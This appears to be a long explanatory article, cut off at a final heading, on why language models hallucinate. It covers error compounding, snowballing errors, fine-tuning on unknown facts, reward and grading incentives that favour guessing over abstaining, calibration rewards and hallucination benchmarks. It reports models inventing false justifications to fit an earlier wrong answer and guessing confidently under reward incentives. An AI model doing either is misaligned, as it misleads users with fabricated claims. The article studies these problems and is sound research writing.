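The algebra is sound, as Miranda (2026) writes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but the formula describes real models only if errors are independent and a model cannot recover from them. It also assumes that any single error makes the whole answer wrong.

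Because of that last assumption, the formula gives the chance that an answer contains no errors at all. In one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, biographies contained about 60 facts after the first sentence, and about 91% of them were true. If the errors were independent, only about 0.3% of such biographies would be free of error, even though about nine in ten facts would be true. If e is constant, a long answer has the same share of false statements as a short one. Errors multiply in the stronger sense of making up a growing share of the answer only if later statements are false more often than earlier ones.

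Many tokens also carry little risk. After "Dante was born", the word "in" is easy to predict, while the name of the city is not. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite evidence that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and propose separate error rates for these k key tokens and the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

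If 45 of 500 tokens are key, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the others are never wrong, the answer is correct 64% of the time. If all 500 had that error rate, it would be correct 0.7% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text does. They have not fitted the model to data, and this suggestion is doubtful for factual writing. Each new sentence of a biography usually adds new facts, so the number of key tokens may well grow in proportion to length. The chance of a correct answer would then still fall exponentially, but more slowly than if every token could be wrong.

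LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). If errors cluster, more answers can be free of them. Suppose each answer makes ten claims and 10% of all claims are false. If errors were independent, 35% of answers would contain no false claims. If false claims came only in runs of five, with at most one run per answer, 80% of answers would contain none and the rest would be half false. But dependence can also raise the number of errors. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks collapsed faster than the formula predicts, typically after 10 to 300 items.

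### How one mistake can lead to another

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of text from its training data, but when it writes an answer, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reported that it makes errors accumulate measurably in generated text.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found a form of this in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The questions take several steps to answer, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong.

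The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and added that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When asked about such claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore had the knowledge to reject most of these claims, but produced them because they fitted the answer already given.

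The error rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues chose questions that are too hard to answer in one step. All the questions in a set also had the same right answer, so for prime numbers, a simple bias towards "no" would produce both the wrong first answer and the right reply to the check. That bias would not explain the results for flights and senators, where the models wrongly answered "yes" first and then correctly answered "no" to the check.

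The models made far fewer errors when they wrote their working before the answer. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, even though both models still wrote one token at a time.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's errors make later errors more likely in a task that requires no stored facts. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns were all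 correct, but they also got worse when those turns contained errors.

### What happens in long factual answers

Recalling facts about a person is very different from adding numbers from a list. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google. The share of facts that were true fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500.

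To see whether early errors caused this decline, they changed a fact in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. The accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall than without the change. The length of the preceding text also made little difference. A 200-word section on someone's career was about equally accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words on another topic.

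Accuracy did depend on how much the model wrote about one topic. It was 2 to 3 points higher when GPT-4o wrote 200 words on each of two topics, such as early life and career, than when it wrote 400 words on one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its more reliable facts first and then fills the remaining space with doubtful ones. The early errors they tested were mild, because a birth date that is off by a year hardly affects the rest of a biography. A wrong profession might have led to more errors.

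Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that one error makes another more likely, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. He studied open models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, without reasoning, and had Claude check their claims on the web. In answers that mixed true and false claims, the smallest Qwen3 model's next claim was false 74% of the time after a true claim and about 80% of the time after a false one, a ratio of 1.08. For the 8-billion-weight version, the rates were 29% and about 50%, a ratio of 1.71.

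On one set of questions in Chakrabarti's study, the largest Qwen3 model got worse faster than the smallest over the course of an answer, but was still far more accurate at the end. At the start, about 11% of the largest model's claims were false, compared with 63% of the smallest's. The reported relative increases of 153% and 14% would bring these rates to about 28% and 72%. Chakrabarti concludes more broadly that bigger models are less reliable, which these figures don't show.

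Zhao and colleagues also found that errors tend to cluster, with a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring claims. This means a claim is roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be false if it follows a false claim than if it follows a true one, compared with about 20 points in Chakrabarti's 8-billion-weight model. But clusters don't prove that one error causes the next. A model writing about an obscure period of someone's life may get several details wrong in a row because it has learned little about any of them.

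Chakrabarti's best evidence for a causal link is an experiment in which a stronger model checked text as a weaker model wrote it. Where the two models' probabilities differed sharply, a program made the weaker model less likely to choose the tokens they differed on most, while keeping the average difference the same. False claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. However, the adjustment relies on the stronger model's probabilities, so part of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

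He also found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. A detector that relies on disagreement among samples may therefore catch the first false claim and miss the ones that build on it.

### Whether a model can recover

A model can't delete a wrong token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and continue with a correction. Reasoning models, which write out a draft before they answer, can also keep a mistake in the draft out of the answer. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Their drafts did not refer to the earlier totals, so the models seem to have avoided the mistakes by working out each sum from scratch. Telling models that weren't trained to reason this way to check their answers did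 not fully solve the problem.

When GPT-5 had to do all the additions in a single turn, it could handle 2,176 steps and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. Under LeCun's formula, this would mean about one fatal error in 10,000 steps. Because e can be this low, the formula is of little use for predicting a system's accuracy until someone measures e for that system.

Correction is less common when the mistake is in the prompt. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models science and programming questions that came with either a true or a false statement. Accuracy was 7.7 points lower on average when the statement was false, and models openly corrected the false statement in only 2–39% of responses. Larger models within a family corrected it more often. The researchers planted these statements, so the test does not measure how often models correct their own mistakes.

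A longer draft also gives a model more chances to make mistakes. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) attributes nearly 70% of hallucinations in the reasoning models it studied to facts that the model had learned but got wrong because of the preceding text. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes drafts that repeat the same flaw in a loop. These findings leave open whether reasoning makes factual answers more accurate overall, but Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, found no well-matched comparison in which better reasoning made a model less factually reliable.

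### What random sampling adds

Random sampling can produce a false statement even when the model gives the true one a much higher probability. Suppose an answer makes 50 independent claims, and the model gives the true version of each a 97% probability. Random sampling then produces 1.5 false claims per answer on average, and only 22% of answers have none. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would get all 50 right in this simple case. A false claim produced by sampling can also lead to more errors if the model builds on it.

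Greedy decoding does not help when the most likely answer is false. With it, Gemma 2 would name BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 every time, and a model asked repeatedly for a stranger's birthday would give the same wrong date instead of different ones.

Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely answer. For example, a model that writes the month first might give July a probability of 30%, spread evenly over its 31 days, and June 25%, all of it on the 15th, with less for every other month. Greedy decoding would then start with July and end with a date that has a probability of about 1%, although 15 June has 25%. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and compares them later, could find 15 June. Zhang and colleagues wanted to try it on their questions, but OpenAI's interface did not support it.

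Randomness made little difference in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results, and raising the temperature to 0.9 changed GPT-4's error rate only from 83% to 82%. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling did not cause the false facts in their biographies. In Chakrabarti's experiments, errors still followed errors under greedy decoding.

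### Which errors would remain without word-by-word writing

A birthday takes only a few tokens to write, so errors can hardly accumulate. With an e of 1%, LeCun's formula gives a three-token answer a 97% chance of being correct. But a model with no information about the person will almost always get the date wrong, and producing the whole date at once would not help.

The statistical bounds that Kalai and colleagues proved do not depend on how a model generates its text either. The researchers consider word-by-word writing no more significant, statistically, than people speaking one word at a time, though they acknowledge the temptation to blame openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which leave a model no good way to continue. A model that could go back and replace the opening with "I don't know" would still have to detect that it lacked the date.

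Asking about a claim separately in a new session helps to distinguish the causes. If the model now rejects the claim, as GPT-4 usually did with its false factors, the earlier text probably caused the error. Working through the problem before answering, or starting again without the mistake, can prevent many such errors. If the model still gives a false answer, it probably lacks the fact, as with a stranger's birthday, or has learned a false one, as with the myth about the brain. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes a similar distinction for planning problems, where a program that lets the model backtrack may fix errors that build up during generation, but not failures that the model learned in training.

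Long biographies can contain both kinds of error, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that missing knowledge explains most of the decline in accuracy with length. GPT-4o could have avoided some of those errors by stopping when it ran out of reliable facts, but it had been asked to write 500 words.

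## Why do models guess instead of saying that they do not know?

A request for 500 words pushes a model to continue after its reliable facts run out. But models also guess when a question is short and they could simply decline. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. The answers were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of them wrong. (One organisation with these initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

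All three chatbots had gone through post-training, when developers could have taught them to decline to answer. Post-training can also teach a model to guess, if the example answers contain facts the model never learned or if "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer.

### Training on answers the model does not have

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and several other researchers suspected that some post-training examples teach models to invent answers. For instance, an example answer might give the birthplace of a poet whom the pretraining text never mentioned. Training on that answer shifts the weights towards naming a place, although nothing the model learned in pretraining supports it.

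Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. To find out what the model already knew, they took questions based on Wikidata and put each one to it in ten prompts with different worked examples. They collected one greedy answer and 16 random samples from each prompt, or 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, and 36% of the facts were unknown by this test.

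They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on small sets of examples, all the same size but with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only with what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions was lower the more unknown examples the set contained. A simple formula fitted the results well:

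accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the same for unknown examples. When half the examples are known and half unknown, learning the unknown half lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% at the fiftieth pass.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown. On facts that the original model had always got right with greedy decoding, accuracy fell from 95.6% at its peak to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Learning unknown facts about the locations of places also made the model worse at other kinds of question, such as who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support.

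Another possible explanation is that new facts may have overwritten old ones, as they did in Zucchet and colleagues' small models. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so they could also displace the right answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy in a model that always answered, so their results cannot distinguish a habit of guessing from a loss of knowledge. They also tested only one model.

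Developers can limit the harm by stopping early or by removing the unknown examples. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 matched their training examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. But the unknown examples can be useful if they have different answers. When the researchers changed the answer for every unknown fact to "I don't know", the model began to decline. At the peak, this had the following effect on the test questions:

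| Answer given for unknown facts in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The change removed more than half of the false answers, but the model also gave about 7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. The change also stopped the decline with longer training. The same 61.8% of the answers the model gave were right at the peak and after 50 passes.

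### How training examples shape a guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, use the training loss to explain how models guess. When a model cannot connect a question with its answer during training, it can still lower the loss by learning which kinds of answer tend to go with unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and predicted that a model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

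To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the right answer to an unfamiliar question was always B or C, equally often. A model that has not learned which is right gets the lowest average loss by giving B and C a probability of 50% each. That loss is ln 2, or 0.69, compared with 1.39 if it spreads its probability evenly over all four letters. On new questions, the model's probabilities moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. Another model, trained with answers spread evenly over all four letters for both kinds of question, moved towards 25% for each letter.

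The same thing happened with trivia questions and written answers. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more false answers as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions had the answer "I don't know" instead, the model gave that reply more often as the questions became less familiar.

In a third version, the researchers used just as many "I don't know" answers but attached them to questions at random. This model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often. To teach a model when to say "I don't know", a developer therefore has to pair that reply with questions the particular model can't answer, and these differ from model to model.

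Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and receives a numerical reward for each. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points, and in another it earned 0. For a random guess among four options, the average reward is

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

This is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more and the second abstained more. Only the reward for abstaining differed between the two, so this is direct evidence that rewards can cause guessing, at least in a small model.

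Rewarding long answers is harder, because a developer can't check every claim in every biography. The reward model, the second network that scores answers in post-training, can also make errors about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues found that rewards that were too high did more harm than those that were too low, because high rewards encourage the language model to invent details. Training reward models to avoid overestimates made the language model's biographies and plot summaries more factual.

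### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some answer always has a chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above 0. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

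Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, giving that answer earns 0.6 points on average. If a wrong answer costs 3 points instead, the average becomes

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

Abstaining still earns 0, so now it is the better choice. In general, if an answer is right with probability p and an error costs L points, answering is worthwhile when

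p − (1 − p)L > 0

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only when p is above the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold for answering (t) | Average score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. If abstaining gets 0.75 points, for example, answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kang and colleagues' second reward subtracted one and a half times as much for an error as it added for a right answer, so L was 1.5 and the formula gives a threshold of 60%.

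Tests of language models rarely penalize errors, though exams for people often do. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. The ten included SWE-bench, in which models fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

WildBench may still favour guessing. It uses language models to rate replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

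Some developers have started to penalise errors when they score models. Kalai and colleagues cite the 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Under this score, guessing helps a model only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold better than the 0% that applies when errors carry no penalty, but not right for every purpose. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry might lead to an injury.

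They therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The model then has the information it needs to guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is large. Questions usually omit the rule, which is called a closed rubric.

### Four models and 4,326 questions

In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy with 4,326 short questions, from OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). People wrote the questions, and the test's creators selected those that were difficult for GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. The error rates are therefore much higher than on everyday questions.

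The four models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, though the notes *Reproducing the experiments for the paper* list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. To reduce hallucinations, the experiment used a simple consistency check in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they did and replied "I don't know" if they didn't.

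Kalai and colleagues first asked the questions without any scoring rule. They published the scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1, and the difference between the two gives the share of wrong answers, to within about a point:

| Model | Right, wrong, declined | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
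| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed 10 to 32 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 3 to 13 right ones. A user who wanted to avoid false statements would probably accept this. But all four models would do worse with the check on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

The researchers then added a scoring rule to each question, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error, expressed in the prompts as credit for abstaining. In all but one case, the models declined more questions as the penalty increased. Stating a penalty of 1 improved the scores at that penalty even without the consistency check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

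With an open rubric, the consistency check raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, the gain ranged from 0.03 points per question for Claude to 0.12 for GPT-5. With no penalty, it was only 0.01 to 0.02.

With no penalty for wrong answers, abstaining could not raise the score, so Kalai and colleagues instead had the model choose the better of its two answers. The small gain in accuracy came from the second attempt, so it does not show that a system can abstain without losing accuracy. A leaderboard that adopted open rubrics but kept a penalty of 0 would reward good guessing rather than caution. The main evidence for open rubrics is therefore the scores with penalties.

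The models adjusted to the stated penalty, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, while a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of a model's answers were right, even though the rule made a question worth answering only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

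### Two models that change places

The same paper repeats OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, and its figures differ by a few points from those of 2025. The older model is still more accurate under a closed rubric, but GPT-5-mini overtakes it when the question says to make a best guess:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
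| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy under the closed rubric was therefore due to abstention, not to a lack of knowledge. Based on the figures in the first two rows, any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would also have put it ahead.

These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini lost few correct answers by abstaining, because it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100, getting about 6 right and 56 wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the previously declined questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

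### Rewards for declining and for stated confidence

Stating a penalty for false answers in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but a developer can also build the penalty into the rewards during post-training. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two reward schemes. A binary reward scores "I don't know" the same as a false answer. A ternary reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer.

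The paper uses a training method called GRPO, which samples several replies to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model gives three false answers to a question and declines once. The average ternary reward is −0.75, so training makes declining more likely. Under the binary reward, all four replies score the same, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

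On another question, the model might give two right answers and one false one, and decline once. The average ternary reward is then 0.25, and training makes declining less likely, as it should when the model often gets the question right. The binary reward also discourages declining in this case, but it never favours declining over a false answer.

This matches what happened in training. With the binary reward, abstention quickly fell to almost zero. With the ternary reward, the model continued to abstain on some questions. Abstention became more common where none of the sampled answers was right and less common where at least one was.

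The ternary reward has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so its threshold is 50%. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. Declining them all prevents about 60 false answers but also withholds about 40 correct ones. A doctor choosing a dose might want that, but someone looking for ideas to check in a library might not, so any threshold a developer sets during training will be wrong for some users.

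An alternative is to have the model answer and state how confident it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT trained models to do this with a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

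p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, 0.20 if it states 100%, and 0 if it states 0%. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

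The method substantially improved calibration while accuracy stayed high, including on types of questions that were not in the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, made calibration worse.

Calibration alone does not prevent false statements, so a developer still has to set a confidence threshold below which the system withholds its answer. But if the model is calibrated, the developer can choose a different threshold for each use without retraining the model.

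### Whether test scores explain today's guessing

The *Nature* experiment changed prompts and scoring rules, but not how any model was trained. It shows that a developer who wants to top an accuracy leaderboard has a reason to reject a consistency check, but not that any developer did so for that reason. Kalai and colleagues write in their 2025 article for OpenAI that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers use test scores to choose among models and training methods, so the scores indirectly favor models that guess.

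Training can encourage guessing more directly if it uses right-or-wrong rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning models uses them, and in *TruthRL* abstention nearly disappeared under the binary reward. Together, these findings are stronger evidence for the incentive argument than the leaderboards are. But the evidence comes from controlled experiments, and commercial developers can combine such rewards with other training that encourages abstention.

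Some models apparently do say that they do not know. When no scoring rule was stated, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% of the SimpleQA questions and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%, although their developers compete on many of the same tests. OpenAI accepted slightly lower accuracy when it went from o4-mini, which declined 3%, to GPT-5-mini, which declined 63%. Developers therefore have a good deal of choice about how often their models guess, even if the pressure to guess is real.

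Open rubrics also have practical limits. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people seldom state an error penalty when they ask a chatbot something, so a model that abstains appropriately under a stated penalty might still guess in ordinary conversation. Their scoring also covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It leaves out replies such as "I would guess Florence, but I'm not sure", which may be more useful than a flat answer or a refusal.

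Abstaining also helps only if a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. After the consistency check, between 9% and 20% of all questions still had wrong answers, mostly because a model had given two matching false answers. Changing the penalty does little to prevent such errors. Suppose a model is 97% confident in each of a group of answers, but only 80% of them are right. Even with a penalty of 9, it would answer, because 97% is above the threshold of 90%. Its average score would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0.

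Kalai and colleagues are optimistic that models can learn their limits, and they argue that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in that language, but one that has learned some Māori has the harder task of working out which questions it can answer. Birthdays pose the same problem, because a model learns some people's and not others', and Guo and Li's calculations suggest that reliably telling the two groups apart takes a lot of memory.

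## How often are current models wrong, and what do size, reasoning and search change?

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 57% of the questions in the AA-Omniscience test, more than any other model. Its "hallucination rate" on the same test was 86%. Both figures can be true because they have different denominators.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The models being tested answer from memory.

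Each model gets a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for April 2026, GPT-5.5 has a net score of 20. It must therefore have got 57 − 20 = 37% of the questions wrong, and it declined the other 6% or answered them only in part. The hallucination rate leaves out the right answers:

hallucination rate = wrong/(wrong + partial + declined) = 37/43 ≈ 86%

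GPT-5.5 was thus wrong on 37% of all questions, or about 39% of those it answered. The 86% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it either got wrong or did not answer.

A model can have a very low hallucination rate even if it has learned few facts. In June 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model whose name suggests about a billion weights. This rate means that 99% of the questions it didn't answer correctly ended in a refusal or a partial answer.

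### A year of results

The table shows how some leading models performed between November 2025 and November 2026. Artificial Analysis publishes some of these percentages, and the rest can be calculated from those.

| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
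| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test from October 2026 that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, so the table probably understates progress. In November 2025 only three models had a net score above zero, and the best was 4.8. On 1 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

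Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. But its net score was not among the top three, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right and declined, or only partly answered, about half or more.

Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 is the better source depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Per 100 questions, Fable gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, Carbon scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.54 points. Carbon declined or partly answered more than a third of these questions, a far larger share than Gemini 3 Pro declined on SimpleQA.

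Developers could have trained their models on the public questions. Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions across 86 models and found an average difference in net score of 0.2 points, so any such training probably did not affect the results much.

### Conversations in which every claim needs a source

AA-Omniscience uses short questions with one right answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers in three-turn conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One legal question is about a mechanic on trial for assault, who had told a witness the night before that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether the witness may testify about that statement.

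After each of the first two replies, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three fields other than programming. They took up to five claims from each reply, which gave at most 1,500 claims per model and field. A checking program searched the web up to five times for each claim and opened full web pages and PDFs when necessary. It checked whether the cited work existed as described and fully supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In programming, the program checked each reply as a whole for invented software packages, imports and functions.

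| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model cites a real paper that does not support it, so these rates are not shares of false statements. For legal claims, the checker is also told to reject a citation with the wrong year and a claim that its source only partly supports. The average is also hard to interpret because it combines per-claim rates from three fields with a per-reply rate from the fourth.

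The checker also makes mistakes. On more than 120 claims about research, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the contents. The annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. Errors of this size could shift the rates by several points but could not account for a rate of 84%.

All the models in the study came out in 2025, so they are older than the current leaders on AA-Omniscience.

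### Bigger models know more but do not always guess less

In HalluHard, larger models made fewer unsupported claims. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the standard GPT-5. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. The developers do not publish how many weights these models have, and the versions may also differ in training.

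Newer training can matter as much as size. With reasoning switched off in both, GPT-5.2 had an average rate of 58.8%, 13 points lower than GPT-5, which is about the same as the gap between GPT-5-nano and the standard GPT-5.

AA-Omniscience measures knowledge and guessing separately, and a model's size seems to affect mainly its knowledge. When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy partly because of its size, which Elon Musk had given as 3 trillion weights. Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues list Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest of its family, among the models with less knowledge but higher reliability, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning among those with more knowledge but lower reliability.

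The two tests' results are compatible because HalluHard calculates its rate over the claims a model makes, while AA-Omniscience calculates its rate over the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. If a larger model has learned more facts, more of its claims will be correct. But its post-training largely determines whether it declines to answer when it lacks a fact.

### Reasoning helps some models

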